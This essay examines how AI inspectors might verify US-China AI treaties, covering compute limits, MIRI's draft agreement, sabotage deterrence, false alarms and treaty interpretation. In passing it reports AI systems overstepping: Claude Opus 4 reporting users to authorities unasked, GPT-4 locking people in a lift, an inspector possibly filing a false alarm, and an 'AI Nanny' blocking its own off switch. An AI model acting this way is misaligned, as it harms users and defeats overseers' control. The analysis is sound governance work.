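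The chips and the people using them may also be in different countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had just tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. An inspector who found a forbidden run in such a data centre might not know who had ordered it.

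A cheat could also divide a run among several firms or countries. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) treats this as a different problem from finding a hidden cluster. Ten sites could each do 2 × 10²³ FLOP, staying below a limit of 10²⁴, and together do twice what the limit allows.

An AI inspector that read the records at all ten sites might notice that the pieces belonged together. However, designers want its memory erased after each session, because inspection is acceptable only if it protects secrets, and this makes such attribution harder. The parties could let it keep hashes of the models it sees, but a cheat could alter each copy slightly so that the hashes wouldn't match.

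### Acting on a one-word verdict

Secrecy also makes a verdict harder to act on. If an AI model in a sealed room at a Chinese military site reported a violation, the American president would have to ask allies to join in sanctions without being able to show them the data the model had analyzed. China would say the model was wrong, and few outsiders could tell whether it was.

Nuclear inspectors had better evidence than an AI monitor would have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured neutrons from the warheads, and experts could check such measurements against objective standards. The paper argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm before it happens. Chip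 counts and power readings come fairly close to that kind of evidence for a rule about the amount of computing, but a model's assessment of the purpose of some research does not.

A treaty could deal with this by using the AI's verdict only as grounds for human inspection. A flagged site would have to admit inspectors within a few days, and refusing them would itself violate the treaty. Other governments could see whether the inspectors had been let in, even without access to what the model read. A false alarm would then expose some of an honest state's secrets, but the treaty would be more likely to survive.

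Governments can still disagree about how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that during nuclear test-ban talks in early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from the science. The treaty the powers signed later that year left out underground tests.

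Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was a real possibility, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to the cheat. A government that disliked an AI treaty could treat every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification had failed.

Daley's larger worry is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Analysis that catches more cheats can also extract more secrets from the same data. The inspected side then supplies less data, which leaves the other side with more doubt, so it asks for more access. An inspector that can give only a few fixed answers could slow this cycle, but Daley thinks no one has shown that evidence of compliance can be separated that cleanly from a state's other secrets.

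### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for what should follow a detected violation is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four MIRI researchers published in November 2025. It is meant to stop people from developing superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they can do so safely.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would make the main decisions. A technical body would track chips and receive reports. Most of the limits apply to the computing used in training.

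| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with similar exceptions |

These limits are low enough that developers could no longer train a model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. A secret cluster just below that size would need about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

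A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The MIRI researchers based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. If the Council approved a challenge inspection, the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

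The draft also treats unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. But this makes false alarms more serious, because overestimating the size of a training run could lead to a charge of trying to build superintelligence.

The procedure has a large gap. The Council acts only by consensus, so either of the two leading powers could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having each of them run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns.

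Any party with credible evidence may also take what the draft calls Protective Actions, without first asking the Council. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. Except in an emergency, they are meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The Council reviews them afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. They seem unlikely to keep that promise if one nuclear power bombs another's data centre based on disputed evidence.

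A state could also cheat openly, and then detection would hardly matter. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s in monitored facilities and expels the inspectors. Everyone would know at once, but the chips could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ in a month. If another country first asked for an explanation and then for an inspection, about six days could pass before anyone entered the site, even if the Council agreed immediately. By then the chips could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the limit.

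The limit is deliberately cautious, so a model somewhat above it might not be dangerous. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them would give other countries much more time, perhaps a decade. They chose to leave the chips in place so people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on governments being willing to act quickly. They also say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

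### A threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage from the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world with AI will disable the rival's project, because its own survival is at risk whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it. If every state expects such sabotage, none has much reason to try for dominance.

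The threatened response starts with spying and escalates to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes, and finally a wider conflict involving targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. They reject a voluntary pause because they think states can't verify it and some would break any treaty without the threat of force. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke each step, and to build data centres far from cities.

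An AI inspector would have a useful but smaller role here. It could report that a data centre was only running consumer services, which would give a rival less reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible". They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that threat could help make verification possible.

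Sabotage changes the payoff example because it leaves a cheat worse off than an ordinary race would, but it also makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose that a cheat whose project is sabotaged gets 0 instead of 1, and that an honest side attacked after a false alarm also gets 0. Restraint is then better if p × r exceeds (1 + 3q)/4. The inspector that failed earlier, with p = 90% and r = 30%, now narrowly succeeds, but only if q is below about 3%, because p × r is 27% and the threshold is already 25% when q is zero.

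*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this form of deterrence could lead to military escalation. States may also get better at protecting their AI projects from hackers and saboteurs, partly with the help of AI surveillance. If hacking and sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a government would have to choose between a very dangerous attack and doing nothing.

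*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes the threat of sabotage seriously as a possible default, but points out that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. A state that could see a project but not stop it would have a high p and a low r. A state that could attack but had poor information might hit the wrong target.

Past attacks on nuclear programs suggest that sabotage delays a determined state more reliably than it stops one. The MIRI draft cites Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite American cyber sabotage. A delay could be enough for an AI treaty if inspectors kept watching and the parties were ready to act again.

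### When more information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of an AI race in which the danger of disaster can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, even when the information is accurate.

In the model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus its safety. The team with the most progress builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. The number e measures enmity, from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it regards losing to a rival as no better than a disaster.

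Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake it. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%.

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability has a reason to be more careful, because it might give up safety in a race that it would have won or lost anyway. If e is 1 and each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. With full information, the average risk is about 67%, because the average lead is one third. Information raises the risk when teams learn that the race is close, but a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

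This result depends on several assumptions that a treaty is meant to change: that the winner takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that the teams can neither make a binding agreement nor stop each other. The information also concerns how capable the teams are, whereas a treaty inspector reports whether they are keeping a rule, which reveals little about who would win if the race resumed.

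Other parts of verification do reveal capability. A chip registry shows how much computing each side has, and Daley notes that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can bring more into use. If the treaty later collapsed, two closely matched powers would then race knowing how close they were. In the payoff example, such a race might be worth 0.5 to each side instead of 1. Without false alarms, that would lower the p × r needed to deter cheating from 33% to 29%, but it would make a collapse worse for both sides. This is a good reason for an inspector to report as little as possible beyond compliance.

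### How long a response may take

The time available for a response depends on how fast a secret project can advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is useful evidence because the evaluators saw internal data that companies rarely share. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on models, computing and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

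The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included, and it may not apply to messier real-world work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Suppose a secret project would need 12 months at the old pace to build a dangerous model, and inspectors discover it after three months. The table shows how much time would remain at the speeds METR considered.

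| Speed compared with the old pace | Time the project needs | Time left after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1.4 times | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2.9 times | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |

Doubling the pace of research cuts the time left to respond by two thirds, because discovery still takes three months. Faster inspection would therefore be more useful as AI research accelerated. If an AI inspector found the project after one month, governments would have five months to respond at the doubled pace, rather than three. A secret project might advance more slowly than Anthropic, since it would probably have fewer chips, but a treaty designed for the old pace could still leave governments too little time.

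METR's own work also shows how long an assessment can take, even when the company has agreed to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A treaty inspector would be looking for a clearer violation, but a hostile government would try to slow the inspection.

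As with sealed inspection, outsiders also can't check all the evidence themselves. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR could publish its conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing material. Someone who trusts METR can use those conclusions, but a rival government deciding whether to impose sanctions would want more evidence.

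Governments could save time by agreeing on responses in advance. Daley suggests monitoring training runs in progress, a rapid procedure for challenges, and graduated penalties such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market. He points out that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no warning. Turning off the chips automatically would be faster still, but the system controlling the switch would then make a judgment that the proposal leaves to people.

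### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to an agreement, have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any way of checking each other. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House said the countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for them to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

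The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safeguards for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

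A promise to keep humans involved is hard to verify. A satellite can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply pressed a button. The promise also limits weapons rather than AI development, so both countries could keep it and still race to build more capable models. Bessent said competition between the two countries did not affect the agreement and American companies needed to keep their lead.

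The agreement could still affect how a treaty was enforced. A strike on a data centre would presumably be a major military action, so humans would have to approve it. Requiring their approval would reduce the danger of a false alarm leading straight to an attack, but would limit how fast either government could respond.

The incident channel is more promising in the payoff example because it could raise r. An American official who learned of a suspicious training run in China could ask about it the same day, and Chinese officials could explain the run or shut it down before anyone considered sanctions. Fujimoto and Benz write that Cold War governments used confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. A working channel could be such a measure, and would give both sides some practice handling accusations before they had a treaty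 to enforce.

Daley proposes a further step, in which the two countries would declare very large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could continue to develop AI. This would reduce surprises for both. It would appeal less to a country that expected a short lead to give it lasting dominance, because advance notice of its training runs would help its rival catch up. The United States tightened export restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that it still values its lead highly.

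### States outside a deal

An agreement between the United States and China would leave other countries free to continue. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

An AI inspector could do little about countries that stay outside the treaty, because the sealed room it works in can be built only where a government allows it. The coalition would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants, and its main advantage would be control of the chip supply. MIRI proposes denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay outside. Those countries' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

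Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status could keep it from joining as a state. The draft cites nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement that also includes the United States.

MIRI would also encourage countries to join by letting members use the coalition's computers for permitted purposes and helping poorer countries with the costs of monitoring. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members. These measures should work well on countries that depend on trade with the United States or China, but would work less well on a government like North Korea's, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons despite severe sanctions.

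Denying chips also becomes less effective if research continues elsewhere. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. Members might move forbidden work to a country outside the agreement, and a few leading researchers could take their knowledge there. MIRI would therefore ban members' citizens and companies from helping with prohibited research anywhere.

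Detecting a project in such a country could restart the race. MIRI warns that if members still have their own computers and aren't sure the coalition can stop the project, they may abandon the agreement and race too. Suppose France and India both learn of a secret project in a country outside the deal. They can wait if they expect the coalition to shut it down within weeks, but if they doubt that, each may decide that waiting is too dangerous and start racing because of the inspector's correct report.

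## Where value judgments return

Before an AI inspector can report a violation, people have to tell it what counts as one. It needs little more than arithmetic to report any training run above a fixed limit, but to report dangerous AI development it has to decide what danger is. That comes close to the value loading its designers hoped to avoid.

An instruction leaves a value judgment to the inspector if two inspectors who agree on every fact about a site, including what its staff intended, could still reach different verdicts because one of them cares more about a certain harm.

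| Instruction | What the AI has to work out | Where values come in |
|---|---|---|
| Report any training run above a fixed FLOP limit | How much computing went into one run | People's choice of the limit |
| Report any use that breaks this list | What a use is for, and whether the list covers it | People's choice of the list, and the AI's reading of its vaguer items |
| Report dangerous AI development | What could go wrong, how likely it is, and whether the benefits justify the risk | The AI's own verdict |

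### Counting computation

Even a fixed limit needs definitions. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, then trains it further three months later with another 4 × 10²³. The company has broken the limit if this counts as one run, but not if it counts as two. Negotiators also have to decide whether to count failed attempts and the computing that another model used to write the training data. But they can settle all these questions in advance, and an inspector can apply the answers without any opinion about AI.

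The people who write the treaty still make a value judgment when they choose the limit on computing power, since a lower limit stops more useful projects along with the dangerous ones. Computing power is also only a rough sign of danger, so the inspector will report a harmless translation model above the limit and ignore a dangerous model below it.

Drafters can sometimes turn a rule that seems to need judgment into one that doesn't. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, considered how to verify limits on AI in military systems such as drones. Its inspectors would check whether a drone contained any AI and which functions that AI could command, rather than judge whether the drone used force responsibly. A treaty could designate the parts that AI must not control, such as the part that fires the weapon, as "verification zones", and inspectors would examine only the software in those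 zones. Such inspections would be much easier and expose fewer secrets. However, a drone could pass even if its operator approved every target that an AI elsewhere in the system suggested.

### Checking a list of uses

Cankaya gives examples of rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers could use only approved models, and could not use them for a list of forbidden purposes, such as secret influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with high-risk work in fields like biology. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to guard against is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

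An AI checking such a list has to interpret its words. Suppose a health ministry has a model write 10,000 accurate posts in favour of vaccination, then publishes them under invented names. An AI inspector that reads the ban on secret influence campaigns literally would report the ministry, while one that considers the ban's purpose might decide that its drafters were thinking of hostile propaganda. To apply the word "high-risk", the AI must also estimate harm. For example, a question about how long a virus survives in the air could come from an engineer designing a hospital's ventilation or from somebody planning an attack.

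Models often disagree about such rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 56 rules adapted from ones Anthropic had written for Claude. The models judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. They failed to agree in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two. One of those two required a response to show a desire only for humanity's benefit, and the other required it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

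These figures make the models look more erratic than they were, because the panel counted as split even if only one of the five models gave a different answer. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, the panel would split in about half of the conversations. To split in 85% of them, each model would have to depart from the usual answer about 32% of the time, which is much harder to excuse. The models were also far weaker than today's best.

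He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell every model how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. The other was to rewrite a rule until different ways of reading it gave the same answer more often. Both reduced disagreement, though the best reading method varied from rule to rule. Treaty drafters could test their text the same way before it is signed and send any item that divided the models back to the negotiators.

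### Recognising danger

The instruction to report dangerous AI development doesn't come with a list of what counts as dangerous. A company might train a model to find flaws in software. Hospitals could use the model to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. Two inspectors might agree that the project has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe and a one in five chance of preventing thousands of deaths, yet disagree about whether to call it dangerous. More evidence about the site would not settle their disagreement. They would also have to consider what happens if the company stops, since a less careful rival might build the model instead.

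This is the kind of judgment a sovereign would have to make, although the inspector would only report its answer. The inspector might also interpret "dangerous" much more broadly than the treaty's drafters did. One of the rules He and colleagues tested required responses to minimise existential risks to humanity. When a broad and a narrow reading of this rule gave opposite answers, the models overwhelmingly favoured the broad one. An inspector with the same tendency might report a university course because it trains future AI researchers.

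He and colleagues also describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift. It had to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After a passenger said the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It later decided that keeping them there would do more harm and let them out. An inspector that can only report couldn't lock anyone in, but it could similarly reason from a general aim to a conclusion that nobody intended.

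Governments might prefer the vague instruction anyway. He et al. point out that ambiguous laws are easier to pass because each side can support the meaning it prefers. The United States and China could both sign a ban on "dangerous AI" while disagreeing about what it covered, and the inspector would then have to decide.

### How an AI might interpret a treaty

Lawyers have long applied unclear texts, and an AI could follow their methods. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that obey their instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. An agent ordered to attack a foreign power grid, for example, would refuse if the treaty forbade such attacks. States might then need less intrusive inspections, because the agents would check their own conduct. An AI inspector checking others' conduct would have to interpret the treaty in much the same way.

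Before acting, the agent would look for any provision that the action might breach and consider its plausible readings. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other international law or a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse to act if that exceeded an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty or the tribunal could define. An inspector would need a similar threshold for deciding when to report a doubtful case.

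The usual rules for interpreting treaties come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter should give the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter should also consider later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may look at records of the negotiations.

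These methods could turn a count back into a judgment about harm. Suppose a treaty limits "training", and a company makes a finished model more capable by giving it a growing library of notes, without changing the model's internal numbers. This is not training in the ordinary sense, but an interpreter might include it if the treaty's stated purpose is to stop AI from becoming dangerously capable. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends stating a treaty's purpose clearly, so that AI agents can't exploit loopholes in its wording. That is sensible, but as an inspector gives more weight to the purpose, an instruction to count FLOP becomes more like an instruction to report danger.

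An AI that interprets a treaty could also look for the best reading of the text, as a neutral judge does, or for a defensible reading that favours its own government, as a government's lawyer may. *Treaty-Following AI* expects states to want agents that lean towards their own interests to some degree. If the American and Chinese inspectors each favoured their own government in this way, they could disagree about the same American site even if neither had a hidden loyalty and both understood the evidence. The treaty would have to instruct both models to look for the best reading, and someone else would have to resolve the remaining disagreements.

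It may be hard to tell which method a model has used. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify unwritten international law but did not follow that method. They relied on a general search of the literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking for evidence of what states did and believed. A state could exploit this by filling the internet with its preferred interpretation. The parties could reduce the risk by letting the inspector consult only an authenticated collection of treaty documents, though the model would still have learned from the internet during training.

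### How sure an inspector should be

An inspector will often be uncertain, so people have to decide how sure it must be before it raises an alarm. Let v be the probability that a site is breaking the rule, M the cost of missing a real violation and F the cost of a false accusation. Silence has an expected cost of v × M, and an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − v) × F. The alarm is therefore the better choice when:

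v > F/(F + M)

In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored sites, only about one alarm in 16 was real, so a flagged site had about a 6% chance of cheating. Two governments that agree completely about this evidence could still disagree about whether they want to hear about the site. A government that considers a missed violation 20 times as bad as a false accusation would set the threshold at about 5%, so it would want to hear. If it considered a missed violation only ten times as bad, it would set the threshold at about 9% and would not want to hear.

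The right threshold also depends on the response to an alarm, since F is much smaller if the response is a request for clarification than if it is a missile strike. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

A treaty could therefore set several thresholds for the probability of cheating, perhaps 5% for a written question, 30% for a visit by human inspectors and 95% for sanctions. The inspector would need four possible answers, including silence, so each report could reveal up to two bits of information instead of one. Its probabilities would also have to be accurate, so that about three in ten of the sites it rated at 30% were cheating. This would be very hard to confirm if violations were rare.

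### Exceptions and updates

If a treaty limits the size of training runs but makes an exception for medicine, an AI verifying compliance has to consider a run's purpose as well as its size. A model that designs proteins could help produce a drug or a poison, and a company might describe a general model as medical research to get permission for a larger training run. To decide whether a run was really for medicine, the AI would have to judge the company's intentions. It would also have to make a value judgment if it were asked to decide whether the medical benefits justified the danger.

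People could avoid this by approving each project themselves and giving the inspector a list of hashes of the approved programs and data. The inspector would then only have to check that the programs and data in use matched the list. But this would be slow. If approval took two months, a laboratory that needed a new model during an epidemic would have to wait that long unless somebody had the authority to grant an emergency exception.

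Defence is harder because governments will not want to describe secret projects to a rival. If the treaty exempts military work, a state can move a forbidden project into its defence ministry, but without an exemption, inspectors must examine the country's most secret sites. Better AI can reduce how much such an inspection reveals, but governments still have to decide how much they will reveal to avoid leaving military work exempt.

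Rules also need updating as algorithms improve. An inspector could lower the limit on its own to keep the danger constant, but it would then have to judge how dangerous each new method was instead of only counting.

The treaty could instead include a schedule that halves the limit every year. After five years, the limit would be 1/32 of its original level. But if the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, that requirement would be 1/243 of its original level, and the limit would be nearly eight times too high. People would have to notice the problem and negotiate a new schedule.

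*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that treaties for AI agents could be much longer than ordinary ones, since the agents can read long documents quickly. Such treaties could include rules that apply only if a particular technology appears. The added detail would settle more questions in advance, but the paper warns that a longer text can contain more ambiguities and contradictions.

### A monitor that can look for anything

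A language model that checks conversations against a written description works the same way whether the description concerns biological weapons or political affiliation, so its operator can turn a weapons monitor into a political one by changing only the description. The people being monitored usually can't see the description and have to trust what the operator says it covers.

The same flexibility is useful in a treaty. Cankaya wants the system to record enough detail to check for almost any violation, and wants inspectors to be able to change what they look for without installing new hardware. The parties could then respond quickly to new dangers. But once the equipment is in place, looking for something else would also be quick and cheap.

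Jointly signed plans offer some protection, but in a treaty between governments, only the governments sign. If both governments wanted to find their critics among the users of foreign chatbots, they could agree to a new plan, and the users could not veto it. A strict limit on the number of answers would protect users better. An inspector that could answer only 40 yes-or-no questions could reveal whether each of 40 named people supported an opposition party. One that answered a million questions a day could do this for everyone in a large city within weeks. A government could also run its own copy of the monitor at home without a treaty partner approving the questions.

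An inspector reading a company's messages to check for forbidden training may also find evidence of wrongdoing it wasn't asked to look for, such as bribery or plans for a coup. If it reported everything it considered wrong, governments would see it as a spy and refuse to let it in. If its designers told it to ignore everything outside the treaty, it might have to stay silent about a planned massacre.

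Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it considered "egregiously immoral", without being explicitly told to (cited in He et al.). An AI inspector limited to a few permitted answers couldn't describe a massacre, but it could falsely report a training violation to bring people to the site. Many of the Claude judges that Lynch and colleagues tested gave wrong labels for a similar reason.

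A treaty could allow the inspector to report a few other serious matters, such as preparations for an attack with biological weapons. The parties would have to agree on what those are too, and every addition would give them another reason to fear inspection.

### When an alarm becomes a switch

People can correct many of an AI inspector's mistakes as long as they review its alarms before anyone acts on them. The pace of AI development would make that review harder to maintain. If a state expelled its inspectors, a large site could pass MIRI's proposed limit days before anyone got back in. After one such violation, governments would have a strong reason to let an alarm shut the chips down automatically.

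The parties might give up human approval of shutdowns gradually. At first, every shutdown would need an official's approval. After a violation on a holiday weekend, the parties might agree to shut a site down unless an official objected within an hour. Reviewing 200 alarms a day at two minutes each would take an official nearly seven hours. The official might soon approve almost all of them, and removing the official would then seem to change very little.

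False alarms would do much more harm if they triggered automatic shutdowns than if people reviewed them first. If each of 1,000 honest sites had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, there would be about one a day. With human review, the site's staff would have to answer some questions, whereas automatic shutdowns would close honest sites about 365 times a year, and some of those sites might be running services for hospitals. A saboteur could also plant false evidence in a rival's data centre so that the treaty's equipment would shut it down.

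A temporary pause would be safer. The system could save the progress of one suspicious job, stop it and give people 24 hours to decide whether it should continue. A mistaken pause would do little harm, so the inspector could act on weaker evidence. This seems the best case for automatic enforcement, but the inspector would no longer only report, and an attacker who took control of it could pause every job at once.

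### A mandate to protect civilisation

Some writers have proposed or considered much wider mandates than a treaty on AI. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes from its present condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crime or to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves.

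To show what very effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or call the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

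The AI in this example mostly observes and reports, much like a treaty inspector, and people decide what to do. Keeping an AI's powers narrow therefore does little to limit the power of the people it reports to. Mistakes would also add up, because a system that wrongly flagged one in a million people worldwide each day would report about 8,000 innocent people to officers daily.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general ability to withstand such technologies would require. The critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that Bostrom offers a reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, but does not claim that this reason outweighs every objection.

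Bostrom's argument for surveillance also applies less clearly to an AI race. He thinks intense policing matters most when individuals could cause mass destruction. When the danger comes from competition between powerful states, he is less sure that watching their citizens would help, and he notes that strong control over populations has made past wars bloodier. Better surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but states would still need a way to settle their disputes.

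One objection is over who decides what counts as a threat. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that protecting "humanity" could become a way for a global security elite to pursue its own interests, because humanity has no single voice and somebody has to speak for it. Their argument also applies to a treaty inspector told to report dangers to humanity, but much less to one that counts FLOP. A few powerful states could still choose a FLOP limit that suited them.

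Surveillance could also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want to destroy civilisation. If a surveillance state stopped 90% of attacks but made ten times as many people attempt one, just as many attacks would succeed as before. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which provides little evidence of how large the effect would be. Ćirković prefers mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments could identify the dangerous ones without watching everyone.

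### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, would give an AI the power to act as well as watch. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), he considers a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" that would delay the singularity, a period of extremely rapid change driven by superhuman AI, either permanently or until people understood how to make the change go well.

An earlier essay, Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), describes the system in more detail. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, preventing technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about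 it in advance.

Goertzel's main reason is the speed of technological change. Regulators are slow, and he expects small groups to be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources. The same argument is made for letting an inspector's alarms trigger shutdowns, but Goertzel takes it much further.

Each of the Nanny's goals requires difficult judgments. To avoid doing what most people would oppose, it would have to predict their opinions about events they had never heard of. Even then, it might go along with the persecution of an unpopular minority. A better off switch would threaten its ability to carry out its goals, so it might prevent people from developing one. Such an AI is effectively a sovereign and would need extensive value loading.

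Goertzel admits that nobody could specify the goals precisely. He offers a partial safeguard, which is to give the Nanny a further goal of listening to people who think it has misunderstood its other goals. The Nanny could misunderstand that goal too, but Goertzel accepts this risk because the alternatives might be worse. This comparison is fair if the alternative is no control at all, but much weaker if states could agree on and enforce a few narrow rules.

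### Leaving unclear cases to people

Supporters of an AI inspector can reply that people could settle most of these questions before inspection begins and send the rest to human judges. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends something similar for AI agents. Nobody can write a treaty that covers every situation, so a tribunal would rule on disputes and on hypothetical cases that might arise later. The AI could use those rulings as a guide.

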